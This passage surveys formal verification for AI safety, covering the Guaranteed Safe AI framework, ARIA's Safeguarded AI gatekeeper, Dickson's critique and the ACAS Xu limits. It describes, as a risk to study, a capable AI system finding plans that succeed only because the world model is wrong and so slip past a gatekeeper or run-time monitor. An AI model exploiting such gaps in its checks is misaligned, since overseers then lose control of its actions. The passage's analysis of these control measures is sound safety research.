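Some researchers want to extend this kind of argument to AI systems far more capable than a flight controller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This resembles a control-loop certificate, with the world model in place of the equations of motion. The proof may be probabilistic, for example showing that the chance of harm is below a stated limit.

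The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on this idea, in 2024. Its original plan was to use advanced AI to help write the world models and proofs. A "gatekeeper" built from them would then check what an AI system does in a particular field, such as running an electricity grid.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal proofs cannot give strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof concerns symbols, so its conclusion applies to real objects only as far as the model describes them accurately. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve human bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions, which is rarely feasible.

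Defenders of the framework can accept the point about symbols, since the guarantee is explicitly relative to a world model. Their better reply is that a model can be inexact as long as it contains everything that could happen, just as a relaxation contains every output of a network. VerticalCAS does this on a small scale by allowing for a range of pilot accelerations instead of a single predicted one.

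Like a relaxation, such a model makes safety harder to prove as it includes more possibilities, because the verifier more often finds a failure that could not happen in reality. The model must be wide enough to include what actually happens and still narrow enough for a proof to succeed. Engineers can build such a model for an aircraft's motion over a few minutes, but nobody knows how wide a model of a new molecule's effect on the human body would have to be.

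Errors in the world model are also more dangerous when the AI system is capable. A system that searches for effective plans may find one that works because the model is wrong, whereas an aircraft does not search for situations its designers overlooked. A gatekeeper would approve that plan if it were harmless in the model. Run-time monitors could stop the system when the model's predictions differ from what happens, but this works only if the damage builds up slowly enough to be stopped.

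Dickson's objections are weaker where the environment is a formal system. If an AI system writes a program to sort a list, both the specification and the meaning of the program are mathematical, and a checker can confirm the proof without trusting the system that wrote it. The proof still depends on premises about the hardware and about choosing the right specification, but it doesn't require a model of the human body. For AI systems that act in the physical world, the ACAS Xu results suggest that safety will be hard to prove at larger scales. ACAS Xu had only seven inputs and five possible commands, yet the attempt to prove it safe found collisions even under ideal assumptions.
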